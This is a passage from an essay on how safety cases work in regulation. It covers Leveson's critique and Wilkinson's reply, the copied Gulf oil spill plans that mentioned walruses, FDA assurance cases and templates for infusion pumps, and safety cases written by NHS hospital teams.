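She concludes that analysts should look for ways a system could cause an accident, and that designers should then remove or control those causes. She thinks regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe. In her method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with behaviour that must not happen and look for circumstances that would produce it. A team using STPA found so many ways a new American missile defence system might launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended.

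That supports looking for danger, but it is weaker evidence against safety cases, because nobody wrote a safety case for the same missile system to see what it would miss. Leveson also reports that STPA found problems in a Japanese spacecraft that a fault tree had not. But fault trees start from failure too, so the comparison only shows that one method of looking for danger found problems another missed. A company could also run STPA first and put the results in its safety case. Hawkins, who defends safety cases, agrees that a good one must also examine why the system may be unsafe.

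### Wilkinson's reply

Peter Wilkinson worked for HSE's offshore division from 1991 to 2001, where he helped develop the safety-case system, and he later designed Australia's offshore regulator. He is therefore defending his own work in his review of Leveson's paper. The review, which he first wrote in December 2011, has the same title as her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*.

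Wilkinson's most damaging point is about Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". He says that she gives no source for this and that published North Sea data do not support it. He is right that the claim needs a source. But his own data do not help him much, because the series he refers to begins in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so it cannot be used to compare accident rates before and after that requirement.

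He also thinks she relies too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he calls a seriously flawed model. In her slides, she goes further than the inquiry did, saying it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, whereas Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

Wilkinson mostly agrees with her about confirmation bias. He says this is why Britain and Australia so strongly emphasize rigorous challenge from the regulator, which her paper hardly discusses.

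The value of an accepted safety case as evidence depends heavily on this challenge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of platforms are safe and that 95% of safe platforms get their safety cases accepted. If skilled writers can also win acceptance for 80% of unsafe platforms, acceptance raises the chance that a platform is safe only from 90% to about 91%. Leveson's argument is about this kind of regulator. If the regulator's questions cut that 80% to 20%, as with the kind of regulator Wilkinson's argument is about, the chance rises to nearly 98%.

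Regulating through safety cases is expensive because it takes many inspectors. By Leveson's count, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, Norway had some 100 specialists for 105 installations, and the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She thought that American agencies would never hire enough people and that safety cases there would end up providing no real oversight. Steinzor, a law professor who also opposed bringing safety cases to America, made the same objection. Wilkinson does not dispute the numbers, and he adds that British and Australian regulators seemed to have better status and pay. He and the two critics agree that a safety case without a strong regulator is a bad idea.

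Wilkinson also defends safety cases by arguing that prescriptive regulation has the same weakness. A company that has followed every rule will also believe it is safe, and someone still has to judge whether the rules suit the installation. Leveson's favourite counterexample is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without safety cases. Wilkinson answers that a navy runs a few classes of similar boats, while almost every oil platform is different.

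Ladkin (2014) took this further in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. He knew of companies that submitted the same arguments for the same equipment both to aviation authorities, which do not ask for a safety case, and to bodies that do. The assessors read much the same documents either way, so he could not see why only one group would be biased. This is a fair challenge to the claim that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. It does not show that either group is free of bias, and he based his reassurance about that on his own impressions from teaching logic and working with assessors.

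Ladkin had earlier tried to dismiss the problem by restricting "confirmation bias" to people who act on a belief and grow more confident in it because nothing contradicts them. Leveson (2014) correctly replied, in the same discussion, that psychologists use the term more broadly.

Matthew Squair, an engineer who had changed his mind about safety cases more than once, took a position between the two in *NYTimes* (Squair, 2014). He traced the push for safety cases to the Piper Alpha inquiry and a proposal to model them on business cases. He would trust them more if people with no stake in the outcome reviewed them ruthlessly, and still more if the writer had to argue that the system was unsafe. That would keep the structured argument, which Leveson wants to discard, but change its intended conclusion.

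### Why accident records do not settle the dispute

Supporters of safety cases also appeal to the accident record. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, states that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and stopped once safety cases were introduced. He cites an estimate that the accidents avoided would have cost more than twice as much as the safety cases and the repairs that followed from them. The estimate depends on a projection, based on earlier years, of what would have happened without safety cases.

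Major disasters are too rare for their absence to be convincing evidence that safety cases work. Suppose that accidents on the scale of Piper Alpha happen at random in British waters, once every 25 years on average, and that safety cases make no difference. The chance of 25 years without one would still be 37%. If safety cases halved the rate, the chance would be 61%, only about 1.6 times as high. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson warns that they do not indicate the risk of explosions.

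Several other things changed in the same years. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE's evaluation. Nine companies said that the safety-case regulations had directly influenced their management systems, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. Some managers thought that the shock of Piper Alpha had done more than any regulation. New rules on pipeline valves had also forced companies to alter their platforms. Because these causes overlapped, the prevention of an accident cannot be attributed to any one of them alone.

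HSE reported evidence of "a substantial reduction in risk", but its study used risk figures from a limited number of safety cases, which companies had submitted to win HSE's acceptance. If Leveson is right about how people write safety cases, these figures are an especially poor test of her argument.

The 2003 review by Vectra, a consultancy, is more informative about how companies behaved. It covered the literature on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British system. In the passages Wilkinson quotes, Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases had made companies better at identifying and controlling hazards, mainly by requiring them to examine their operations systematically, which some had never done before. Opinion on safety culture was mixed but generally favourable, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

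These are perceptions, many of them presumably from people whose companies had spent heavily on safety cases. HSE put the industry's bill at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The perceptions still count against the strongest version of Leveson's argument. Zotov says that correcting the deficiencies revealed by the first safety cases cost far more than writing the cases. If so, the writers found faults as well as reassuring evidence, and their employers paid to fix those faults.

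However, the first safety case for an old platform may be the best, because nobody had a previous version to copy and the disaster was recent. Neither the Vectra passages nor HSE's early survey can show whether the fifth revision, 20 years later, made anyone re-examine the platform. Thompson and Taylor suspect that such revisions often don't.

Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York who favoured safety cases in principle, doubted that any industry except perhaps the railways consistently used them properly. He and John McDermid had asked whether anyone could establish, even in principle, which form of regulation works best. Rae thought researchers would do better with smaller questions about individual reviewers that experiments could test.

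### Five spill plans with walruses in them

American law required offshore companies to file oil spill response plans. The Minerals Management Service, which both regulated drilling and collected the government's revenue from it, approved the plans. BP's plan covered its operations across the whole Gulf of Mexico.

On 15 June 2010, while the Macondo well was still leaking, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce questioned executives from BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell. Its chairman, Edward Markey, told them that their five spill response plans were virtually identical and put the shared content at 90%. The same Texas contractor, The Response Group, had prepared all five, and the Minerals Management Service had approved them all.

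Four of the five spill plans mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. BP's plan and two others gave a telephone number for a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, conceded that mentioning walruses was embarrassing.

According to the presidential commission's final report, *Deep Water* (2011), part of the wildlife appendix in BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico was copied from a federal science agency's websites, with no visible effort to check that the text applied to the Gulf. As a result, the appendix included walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live there.

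The mention of walruses did no harm, but it helps show how closely people read the plans. Researchers sometimes plant an error, called a seeded flaw, in a safety case to measure whether reviewers find it, and the contractor had in effect planted one by accident. Anyone who knew the Gulf and read the page attentively would have noticed it. Staff at four oil companies and a federal agency either did not read the page or did not think the mistake worth correcting. This is the best evidence so far that familiar or copied wording can pass through several layers of approval without anyone checking it.

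More seriously, BP's plan overstated how much oil the company could recover. BP claimed access to enough equipment to recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, about eight times the 60,000 or so that the Macondo well released daily at its worst. Skimming vessels recovered about 3% of the oil that escaped. The other companies had offered similar assurances.

The plans do not show that the copying caused this as well. The companies relied on many of the same response contractors, boats and booms, so they had good reason to describe them in the same words. Five separately written plans could have included the same inflated figure, because it reflected what the industry claimed for its equipment, and the regulator might have approved those too. To show that the shared text caused the failure, one would need plans that other companies had written from scratch for the same waters, and a regulator that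 read them more carefully.

The plans also differ from safety cases in purpose. They set out what to do after a spill, so they gave the agency little argument to question. They do resemble templates, because each company adapted a nearly complete document. They are therefore good evidence that people neglect reused text, but they offer little evidence about whether a reusable argument biases those who do read it.

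Copying did have one advantage. The committee had all five plans, and their shared wording let it expose a fault in one and immediately find it in the others. Steinzor notes that British safety cases are confidential, and that only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative may see the whole document. If North Sea operators had copied a paragraph from one another for 20 years, HSE could have found out, but no outsider could.

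### Fantasy documents

A decade before the spill, the sociologist Lee Clarke described plans of this kind in *Mission Improbable* (1999) and called them "fantasy documents". His examples were plans for civil defence in a nuclear war, for evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident, and for cleaning up a very large oil spill in Alaska. The industry had the Alaska plan on file when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989.

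Clarke argues that organisations can plan realistically for events they have met often. When they lack that experience, the public and the regulator still expect them to be in control, so they produce a plan anyway. Its real use is to persuade people that the danger is manageable. Planners, who may believe what they write, often do this by likening the unknown event to a familiar one, as when officials treated evacuation in a nuclear war as a larger version of evacuation before a hurricane.

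Clarke's account fits the Gulf plans well. The industry had cleaned up many small surface spills but had never dealt with a well flowing freely under a mile of water, and its plans treated such a blowout as a larger surface spill. The account also explains why nobody removed the walruses from the plans. If a plan's purpose is to obtain a permit, it has served that purpose once the regulator approves it, and a mistake about wildlife does the company no harm.

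On this view, the template is a symptom of companies needing a plan only to get approval. They could sensibly buy text their competitors had already got approved, whereas a company that expected to use its plan would have wanted its own. Templates might still make matters worse by making fantasy plans easier to produce and giving them a record of past approvals. But the industry's plan for Alaska also failed, and it was not one of five copies, as the Gulf plans were.

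The label is easy to apply after a disaster, when any failed plan can look like a fantasy. Clarke's distinction is more useful beforehand, because it directs attention to whether the organisation has ever done what it promises. The Gulf companies could easily have tested some of their promises, for example by calling the number they gave for their wildlife expert.

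## Infusion pumps: assurance cases and templates in American device regulation

Leveson and Steinzor doubted that American regulators would ever have enough staff to make safety cases work, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had already begun to try. On 23 April 2010, it published draft guidance asking makers of infusion pumps to submit assurance cases. According to *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (Weinstock, 2011), this was the first time an American organisation had officially encouraged their use for safety-critical systems.

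The results FDA later reported concern safety cases in general. The industry also wrote its own template, and a group of academics proposed replacing official standards with templates, but nobody seems to have published a trial of either.

### The pumps that failed

An infusion pump delivers drugs, nutrients or other fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. American hospitals had an estimated two million of them in 2006. According to FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps from 2005 to 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen recalls were in the most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) held a meeting on pumps with FDA, and AAMI's report on it, *Infusing Patients Safely* (2010),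 gives the number of reported deaths as 710.

A report does not prove that the pump caused the harm, but FDA concluded that many of the problems came from poor design. On one pump, a fault called "key bounce" sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100. Other pumps had screens that did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. Alarms failed to sound, and some pumps gave off sparks or caught fire. A week after the draft guidance appeared, FDA told one manufacturer, Baxter, to recall and destroy all 200,000 of its Colleague pumps in use in the United States. Medical Device Network reports that Baxter had long failed to correct serious faults in them.

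FDA had been dealing with such failures case by case, and the same problems kept coming back. Poor records made this worse. Pat Baird, an engineer at Baxter, examined three years of incident reports and found that even for the most serious incidents, basic questions sometimes had no answer. Manufacturers recorded some causes as "unknown", though later analyses traced many of these to correctable design problems. Such gaps limit any template, because people can add a past failure to a standard list only after somebody has worked out what failed.

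### What FDA asks for

The guidance covers pumps that reach the American market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the maker shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. In the final version, issued in December 2014, FDA recommends that makers organise this information as a safety case. The recommendation is not binding, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law.

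In the safety case, the maker should make a claim about the pump's safety for stated users and conditions of use, then argue from evidence that it has dealt adequately with the causes of each hazard. FDA names four broad hazards: errors in the amount or timing of delivery, delivery of the wrong substance, contamination, and physical injury. Eight tables give examples of more specific hazards and their causes, from air in the line to pets damaging the pump. FDA prescribes no format, but the main claim, the four hazards and the tables supply much of what a template would contain.

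Several of FDA's requests should make a favourable conclusion harder to reach by default. FDA asks manufacturers for a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, much like the one Hawkins added to his insulin pump example. It also asks them to justify the pass marks they choose for safety controls and to consult complaints, recalls and published studies of similar pumps. FDA's reviewers then compare the arguments with data from pumps already in use. This comparison is probably the most valuable check, because it brings in evidence that the safety case's writer did not select.

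It is unclear whether FDA had enough people to do this well. Its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement justifying the paperwork to the White House budget office, says the agency had no plans to add reviewers and did not expect reviews to exceed their usual time limits.

The same statement describes the aim as showing that a pump is "comparably safe", which reflects the 510(k) system's comparison with an existing product. The final guidance refers instead to addressing hazards adequately, but the legal comparison remains. That comparison is a weak test if the older pump has faults that nobody has traced.

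### Thirty submissions

FDA tried the idea on 30 submissions received between April 2010 and August 2012. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer FDA's questions and withdrew fewer submissions, while FDA cleared more pumps and its review time did not change significantly. It does not give the size of any of these changes.

None of these results shows how many hazards makers found, how many designs they changed or how many patients they protected from harm. The extra days are the most encouraging sign, because reviewers may have been asking questions that took substantial work to answer, but makers may just as easily have spent the time learning to draw an unfamiliar kind of diagram.

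The rise in clearances is even harder to interpret. Supporters of safety cases would say that manufacturers understood their pumps better and explained them more clearly, while Leveson would say that manufacturers had become better at persuading the regulator. Either explanation would account for more clearances and fewer withdrawals, so the pilot's results don't favor one over the other. A count of the design changes manufacturers made while writing their safety cases would have been more useful.

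It is also unclear what FDA was comparing the 30 submissions with. FDA announced that it would evaluate assurance cases in January 2011, nine months after the start of the period it counted, so this does not appear to have been a planned experiment. FDA was also making other changes. It offered to analyse makers' software for programming errors, and from November 2011 it inspected all 20 registered pump manufacturers. FDA saw the inspection findings improve, but the inspections themselves could have caused the improvement.

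FDA had been receiving about 31 pump submissions a year. At that rate, it would have received roughly 70 during the pilot, more than twice as many as it included in it. FDA may have chosen only some of them, but makers may also have submitted fewer. Richard Chapman, who headed the FDA branch that reviewed pumps, said that the need to prepare safety cases was slowing submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*. If makers were holding back their weakest designs, FDA would have cleared a larger share of the rest even if its reviewers were no more or less careful than before. That could have been a benefit, like the abandonment of two plant designs at Sellafield. It could also have kept better pumps out of hospitals, as industry speakers warned at an FDA workshop covered in The Gray Sheet's *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory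 Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps*.

The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reports that an official in FDA's device centre judged the makers' first safety cases largely unsuccessful. Weinstock, who worked on assurance cases with FDA at Carnegie Mellon University, told engineers in April 2011 that FDA was finding too few "stepping stones" in submissions, meaning the intermediate claims that connect the evidence to the conclusion. A maker might, for instance, claim that its pump was safe and attach a battery test without explaining how much warning a busy nurse needs before the battery runs out.

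These makers were new to safety cases and had few American examples to copy, so templates are an unlikely cause of their poor arguments. If anything, the complaint is a reason to use templates, which supply the intermediate claims. But a reviewer could then no longer tell from the presence of those claims whether the maker had understood why they were needed.

### Fifty-six hazards at an hour each

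American law requires agencies to estimate how long it will take people to supply the information the government asks for. FDA's draft guidance listed 56 potential hazards, and the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* reports that FDA allowed about an hour for each, or 56 hours for a safety case. FDA assumed that the listed hazards that did not apply to a particular pump would be offset by any unlisted ones its maker found.

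One commenter objected that manufacturers have to re-examine each hazard at several stages of development. FDA doubled its estimate to two hours per hazard, or 112 per pump. Another commenter thought an experienced team would need ten hours per hazard, or 560 per pump. A third had informally surveyed manufacturers and reported an average of 12.83 months of one person's work, with a maximum of 36. At 160 hours a month, that average is about 2,050 hours, some 18 times FDA's figure.

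FDA kept its estimate of 112 hours. It dismissed the survey because the commenter had not explained its method. It also argued that most of the effort goes into finding and controlling hazards, which other regulations already require, so only the extra work of presenting the results should count.

This is defensible as accounting, but it also describes how a list of hazards becomes a form to fill in. The analysis happens elsewhere, and a writer then spends two hours on each item in a list whose length was fixed before anyone looked at the pump. FDA valued the time at $65 an hour, or $7,280 per submission, using the wages of marketing managers and lawyers, who are not the people who would redesign a keypad if the argument for it was weak. FDA may simply have borrowed a standard figure for regulatory paperwork.

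FDA advised makers to write the safety case while developing the pump, to treat the tables as examples and to look for further hazards themselves. Even so, some engineers saw the safety case as a variation on a familiar table. Eubanks and Masters (2011), in *Assurance Cases*, described it as a new form of requirements traceability matrix, which matches each requirement to the test that covers it. FDA does recommend a similar analysis to show that every hazardous situation has at least one control.

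*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) goes further and breaks the guidance into a numbered checklist that a language model can use to assess a manufacturer's documents. The first item on the checklist is FDA's sentence that any newly developed device should have its own unique safety case. FDA wrote that sentence to discourage people from reusing a document without thinking.

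A fixed list still has advantages. FDA's tables include key bounce and accidental double presses, so a maker who works through them has to consider a fault that had already appeared in somebody else's pump. They also include skin reactions, natural rubber latex and materials that the body does not tolerate. Hawkins's example log omitted hazards of this kind, which a maker would have noticed by comparing it with FDA's tables. The danger is that the maker considers only the hazards on the list. FDA's offsetting assumption makes this easy to overlook, because a novel pump with ten new hazards and ten inapplicable ones would still appear to need the standard 56 entries.

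### The industry's own template

The commenter that surveyed the manufacturers had also written an Infusion Pump Assurance Case (IPAC) template. FDA did not name the commenter, but it was presumably AdvaMed, the trade association of American device makers, because AdvaMed's name is on the IPAC template that AAMI later published.

The template is an annex to AAMI's *Medical Device Safety Assurance Case Report Guidance* (2015), a 65-page technical report known as TIR38. The body of the report has chapters on challenging a safety case and on common mistakes, and another annex covers lessons learned. Kelly and McDermid wanted this sort of advice to accompany argument patterns, but a manufacturer in a hurry could use the template without reading the chapter on challenging a safety case.

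Another chapter covers developing a safety case for an existing device. This was unavoidable because FDA also wanted safety cases for modified versions of older pumps, but the Nimrod team went wrong in the same situation.

AAMI replaced the report in 2019. According to a catalogue entry for AAMI's *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), the guidance explains "how to complete an Assurance Case Report in order to comply" with FDA's requirements and includes a detailed but hypothetical example. The publisher thus sells the guidance to makers as help with completing a form to comply with rules, though the catalogue's wording does not prove that they treat the exercise this way.

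The survey suggests that safety cases took far more effort than copying a template would. It does not show how much of the year went into examining the pump and how much into writing the document. It also does not separate companies that used the template from those that did not, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two groups.

### Templates in place of standards

Wassyng, Singh and colleagues, in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, would give templates a much larger role. They point out that pumps were failing even though international standards already governed their development. Those standards mostly prescribe a process, and a company can follow a good process and still make a bad pump. They want a template for each type of product to serve as the standard instead. Manufacturers, academics and regulators would write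 it together before any particular device existed. It would contain a complete argument, examples of the required evidence and the criteria it must meet.

Part of their argument is that FDA reviewers, who evaluate thousands of device submissions a year, can't learn where the arguments in safety cases usually fail if every case has a different structure. Nor can anyone correct a flaw once for everybody.

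Wassyng and colleagues also argue that copying would be worse without templates. They expect makers to reuse parts of old safety cases whatever the regulator prefers, and to do so haphazardly, with all the problems that Kelly and McDermid described. They add that the person copying an argument may never have understood it. The walruses in the Gulf spill plans support their argument, since those plans came from private copying that no public body had organised or checked.

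The acceptance criteria may be the best part of the proposal. FDA's guidance lets the maker choose a pass mark and justify it, and a maker who wants to sell the pump can probably justify whatever score it achieved. A template could set the mark before anyone ran the trial, which works against confirmation bias more directly than any other feature of a template. But the benefit depends on who sets the mark. Manufacturers would sit on the committee and might prefer a mark that their existing pumps already meet.

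The group's own template starts from the claim that the device does what it was designed to do, with tolerable risk, in its intended setting. Four claims support it:

- The requirements for the system are correct, and include the necessary safety and security constraints and the needs of the people who operate it.
- The finished system complies with those requirements adequately and has not added any uncontrolled hazards.
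- The system can withstand the changes one would reasonably expect over its lifetime without becoming less safe.
- The system still behaves safely when its hardware fails.

Key bounce shows what each of the four claims covers. For the first, a maker would need a requirement that one press enters one digit, and some evidence that nurses also need a warning about unusually large doses. For the second, it would test the finished keypad against that requirement. The third would cover a software update that might switch off the filter against double presses, and the fourth would cover a worn key that sticks. A maker could write all this down only if it knew that keys bounce, and Wassyng and colleagues expect regulators to add such knowledge from their incident reports.

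The fifth element is a written argument that the four claims, if true, establish the main one. The group think most existing safety cases lack this argument. They criticise an example in the GSN standard whose "strategy" box only restates what the arrows already show. A writer may have a sensible reason for dividing a claim into two parts without having shown that the parts together establish the claim.

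This template deliberately departs from usual practice by placing hazards only at its lower levels. The group worry that a device can be safe in theory but so inconvenient that people bypass its protections. They mention reports that staff removed a protective cone from radiation machines because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. FDA's tables contain a similar hazard for pumps, in which nurses bypass drug dose limits that don't suit the treatment or appear too often. A safety case that only checks off hazards might count the dose limit as a control without addressing whether nurses can work with it.

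The template includes a prewritten claim for every maker to support, that the finished system has added no uncontrolled hazards, which nobody can demonstrate. An honest maker would have to explain what it had searched for and how, but a less careful one would cite its hazard log, leaving the reviewer with only the claim that all hazards in the log are mitigated.

Wassyng and colleagues concede that a template "always opens the door for 'mindless compliance'". They expect the assumptions, evidence requirements and acceptance criteria to guard against it, and note that the maker still has to supply its own product's details. These safeguards are reasonable, but nobody has measured how well they work.

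In their section on evidence of benefits, Wassyng and colleagues rely on one example. Patients had died because of buffer overflows in pump software, a programming error that commercially available tools can easily detect. The FDA now recommends that manufacturers run such a tool on all of a pump's software and submit the results. Wassyng and colleagues treat this as a small piece of a template, with a claim (the software is free of common errors), an argument (the tool found no errors that remain unresolved) and evidence (the tool's results). A fixed requirement like this could save lives, but an ordinary standard could include it in one line, without the surrounding argument.

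### Does familiarity make reviewers better?

The argument about learning depends on reviewers examining a template more critically once they know it well, but Weinstock, who also favours reuse, expected them to examine it less.

Weinstock's example is an argument pattern for keypads, not a whole template. The maker asserts that the standard keypad argument applies and supplies a checklist of evidence that, among other things, the keys are far enough apart, their labels are clear, and the design prevents bounce. FDA could then review the device "without ever looking at the argument", though the argument would be available if needed. He presented this as an advantage because it would save evaluation time.

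He may be right for a keypad. If experts have examined an argument thoroughly, asking every reviewer to repeat the exercise is wasteful, and the time might be better spent on the test results. But his condition is that the standard argument has to apply, and a reviewer may not notice when it doesn't. A pump with a touchscreen has no mechanical keys to bounce, but a drop of saline on the glass might register as a touch. A reviewer who goes through the checklist would find evidence of good spacing and clear labels, and nothing would prompt them to ask about liquid on the screen.

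Weinstock's checklist includes a trouble-free history for the keypad or for similar ones. This is useful evidence if the new pump will have the same users in the same surroundings, but a good record can also give false assurance, as the Nimrod's thirty years of safe flight did.

Wassyng and colleagues' argument depends on reviewers using the time a template saves to look for weaknesses, but in Weinstock's account they would use it for the next submission. FDA reviewers seem more likely to move on to the next submission, because the agency has thousands of them, strict time limits and no extra staff, though this is a guess about its incentives. Neither side offers data on how many errors reviewers find in arguments they have seen before.

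### A unique case from a shared template

FDA says safety cases are specific to a device and any newly developed device should have its own. A strict reading of this would rule out the proposal from Wassyng and colleagues, but on the same page of the guidance FDA encourages makers to use "previously developed high-level safety case structures, or patterns", provided they make sure earlier cases apply to the new system.

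FDA wants each safety case to be unique because it depends on the pump's design requirements, specifications and hazards. The McMaster template leaves those parts blank, which helps reconcile using a template with FDA's wish for a unique case. The template's four main claims would suit a competitor's pump equally well, and that does no harm. There would be a problem if a maker could replace its own name with the competitor's and every sentence about tests and hazards, below those main claims, remained just as plausible.

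Templates fit FDA's advice less well when they supply the acceptance criteria. A hospital pump has trained staff nearby, while someone may use a home pump alone and half asleep. Participants in the 2010 meeting on pump safety blamed some injuries on people using hospital pumps at home and home pumps in hospitals. A single pass mark for alarms would be too strict for one setting or too lenient for the other. The template would therefore need different criteria for different users, and somebody would have to decide which applied to a pump nobody had anticipated.

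*Redesigning Medical Device Assurance*, a chapter also associated with McMaster, addresses a related problem with radiation therapy and focused ultrasound machines. Patients react differently to the same treatment, so a single safety case for the machine and all its clinical uses becomes too complex to give enough confidence. The chapter proposes separate assurance cases for the technology and the treatment. For pumps, a similar division might show which part a template could safely cover, since the argument that the motor stops when a sensor fails varies much less between patients than the argument about a tolerable dose.

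### What outsiders can check

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the safety cases that pump makers have submitted to FDA. The agency treats them as confidential, like the rest of a 510(k) submission, and said in 2014 that it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results. According to FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2017), the agency stopped estimating the paperwork separately that year because its estimate for 510(k) submissions already included it, but the guidance remained in force.

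As a result, even the critics can't show their evidence. Wassyng and colleagues say they have seen real industrial assurance cases without explicit reasoning, but cannot cite them because they are proprietary. A public template would at least give outsiders one good example to read.

The examples researchers discuss openly tend to be academic. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reproduces a safety case for a generic pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. The case includes the claim that overinfusion "is mitigated" but gives no evidence or argument for it. The researchers asked a language model to review the case, and it identified the gap. The public has little besides such examples by which to judge commercial submissions, although an unfinished research example is not a fair basis for doing so.

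Recalls offer a less direct test. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, set out to classify the hazards behind the most serious recalls. In principle, one could compare such a classification with FDA's tables to see whether pumps now fail in ways that the tables omit. This would test the list of hazards, but testing the safety cases would also require knowing which of the recalled pumps had one and what it contained about the fault.

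A count of recalls before and after 2014 would be even harder to interpret. Old pumps stay in use for years, and a company that investigates complaints more thoroughly may recall more of its products. Many errors are also beyond a manufacturer's control. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites a study in which errors affected as many as 60% of infusions, but its list of errors includes incomplete labels and expired medication.

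A later recall shows that the important evidence can turn up in complaints rather than in testing. Medical Xpress (2024) describes an insulin pump that Medtronic had tested on 123 patients over several months with no serious adverse events. In November 2019 the company began an urgent recall because of a problem with the ring that holds the insulin cartridge in place. FDA inspectors learned that Medtronic had logged more than 74,000 complaints about the ring since 2016 and had left more than 800 of them uninvestigated.

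FDA's tables already listed the hazard of a drug reservoir coming loose during normal use. The pump may have reached the market through a stricter procedure to which the guidance only partly applies, so the episode does not show that a safety case failed. But a maker could have written an excellent entry for that hazard in 2016, citing the trial as evidence, and the entry would have become misleading as complaints arrived. FDA tells makers to maintain the safety case throughout the pump's life, which would mean reopening such an entry.

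The FDA holds the safety cases and the recall records. It could check whether manufacturers had listed the hazards that later led to recalls, what evidence they had offered, and whether those who used the industry's template had done better than the rest.

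## Safety cases in the British health service

Outsiders cannot read the safety cases that pump makers send to the FDA, but researchers have read 13 written in British hospitals. The hospital teams were new to safety cases, and their work shows what people write when they do not need a regulator's approval. It is evidence about safety cases in general. The National Health Service (NHS) also has standards that call for safety cases for its software, and one software maker has published a template for them with most of the answers filled in.

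### Thirteen safety cases from hospital teams

In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied the Safer Clinical Systems programme, the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways. A pathway is the series of steps in a kind of care, such as prescribing medicines for patients admitted to hospital as emergencies. A team at Warwick University designed the programme, and the Health Foundation, a charity, paid for both the programme and the study. Eight hospital sites took part from 2011 to 2014, and five of them continued until 2016 along with one new site.

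Each site chose its own problem. One worked on medicines for patients with Parkinson's disease, another on the handover from daytime to out-of-hours staff, and several on prescribing errors. In the first phase the teams had training, a manual and expert advisers. The programme gave them a report format rather than a template. Each safety case was meant to describe the pathway, the hazards and the controls, make a "safety claim" about how safe the pathway now was, and give a "confidence argument" explaining how the team had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable. The teams wrote their safety cases for their hospitals' senior managers.

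The researchers spent more than 850 hours observing the work and conducted 143 interviews, 15 with executives and board members and the rest with the teams and programme leaders. They expected 14 safety cases, but one site struggled with the programme and never produced one. The main text was typically about 20 pages long, though one submission ran to 360 pages with its appendices. Eleven of the safety cases gave the number of hazards identified, which ranged from 5 to 99, with a median of 22.

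Looking for hazards was the most successful part of the exercise. The teams mapped their pathways step by step and talked to the staff who did the work. One participant described learning about practices that people who had been at the hospital for years had never noticed. The teams found poor communication, badly planned services and important tasks that nobody was clearly responsible for. They also found hazards they had no power to remove, such as low staffing.

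None of the 13 safety cases contained an unambiguous claim of safety supported by a strong argument. Some listed the project's activities instead of a claim. Others compared the risk from each hazard before and after the team's changes, without judging the pathway as a whole. No team explicitly discussed whether its risks were as low as reasonably practicable. One team reported 99 ways in which its pathway could fail, judged the reliability unacceptable and said the hospital needed a radical redesign.

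This suggests that asking for a proof of safety is not enough to produce one. The programme asked every team to explain how it had reduced the risks sufficiently, which presumes that it had, but most teams did not argue that they had. Some may not have known how to. Liberati and colleagues note that the teams lacked expert help with safety science, and that some did not understand how their evidence supported a claim. But inexperience does not explain the team with 99 failures, which reached a clear but unfavourable conclusion.

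The writers' interests may explain more. Some teams hoped that a safety case would win them attention and money from senior managers, and a team that wants more nurses has reason to show that its ward is dangerous. BAE had the opposite incentive when it presented its unfinished work on the Nimrod. Any confirmation bias among the hospital teams could therefore have led them to overstate the danger, and nobody appears to have checked whether they did.

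Even these writers were not completely candid. An observer noted that one team discussed changes it thought worthwhile but left some out of the written record because it knew they would be impossible. Some sites also claimed improvements that statistical analysis did not support.

### How senior managers received them

One team told its hospital's board that its processes were unsafe, which is what a safety case should make possible. One manager said a safety case would be easier to act on than the other safety data managers received, because an unsafe part of the system would always take priority. Another could not see how it differed from the risk register the hospital already kept.

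Other managers doubted they should act on the findings at all. A safety case might reveal a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone, while the hospital was still dealing with hazards that already had. One manager compared this to councils waiting for a death before they pay for a pedestrian crossing. Boards have a legal duty to respond to risks they know about, so managers feared that a safety case for one pathway would draw money away from a more dangerous pathway that had no safety case. Writing one for every pathway would not help, since a hospital has hundreds of pathways and nobody would read all the safety cases. Another manager worried about the media getting hold of a safety case.

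Most sites introduced some controls. When problems had organisational causes, the teams often relied on training and new procedures, which are weak remedies for a shortage of staff. Senior managers could not solve some of these problems because the solutions depended on other organisations or on national funding. The study could not establish whether the safety cases made patients safer, partly because the hospitals' data on processes and outcomes were poor.

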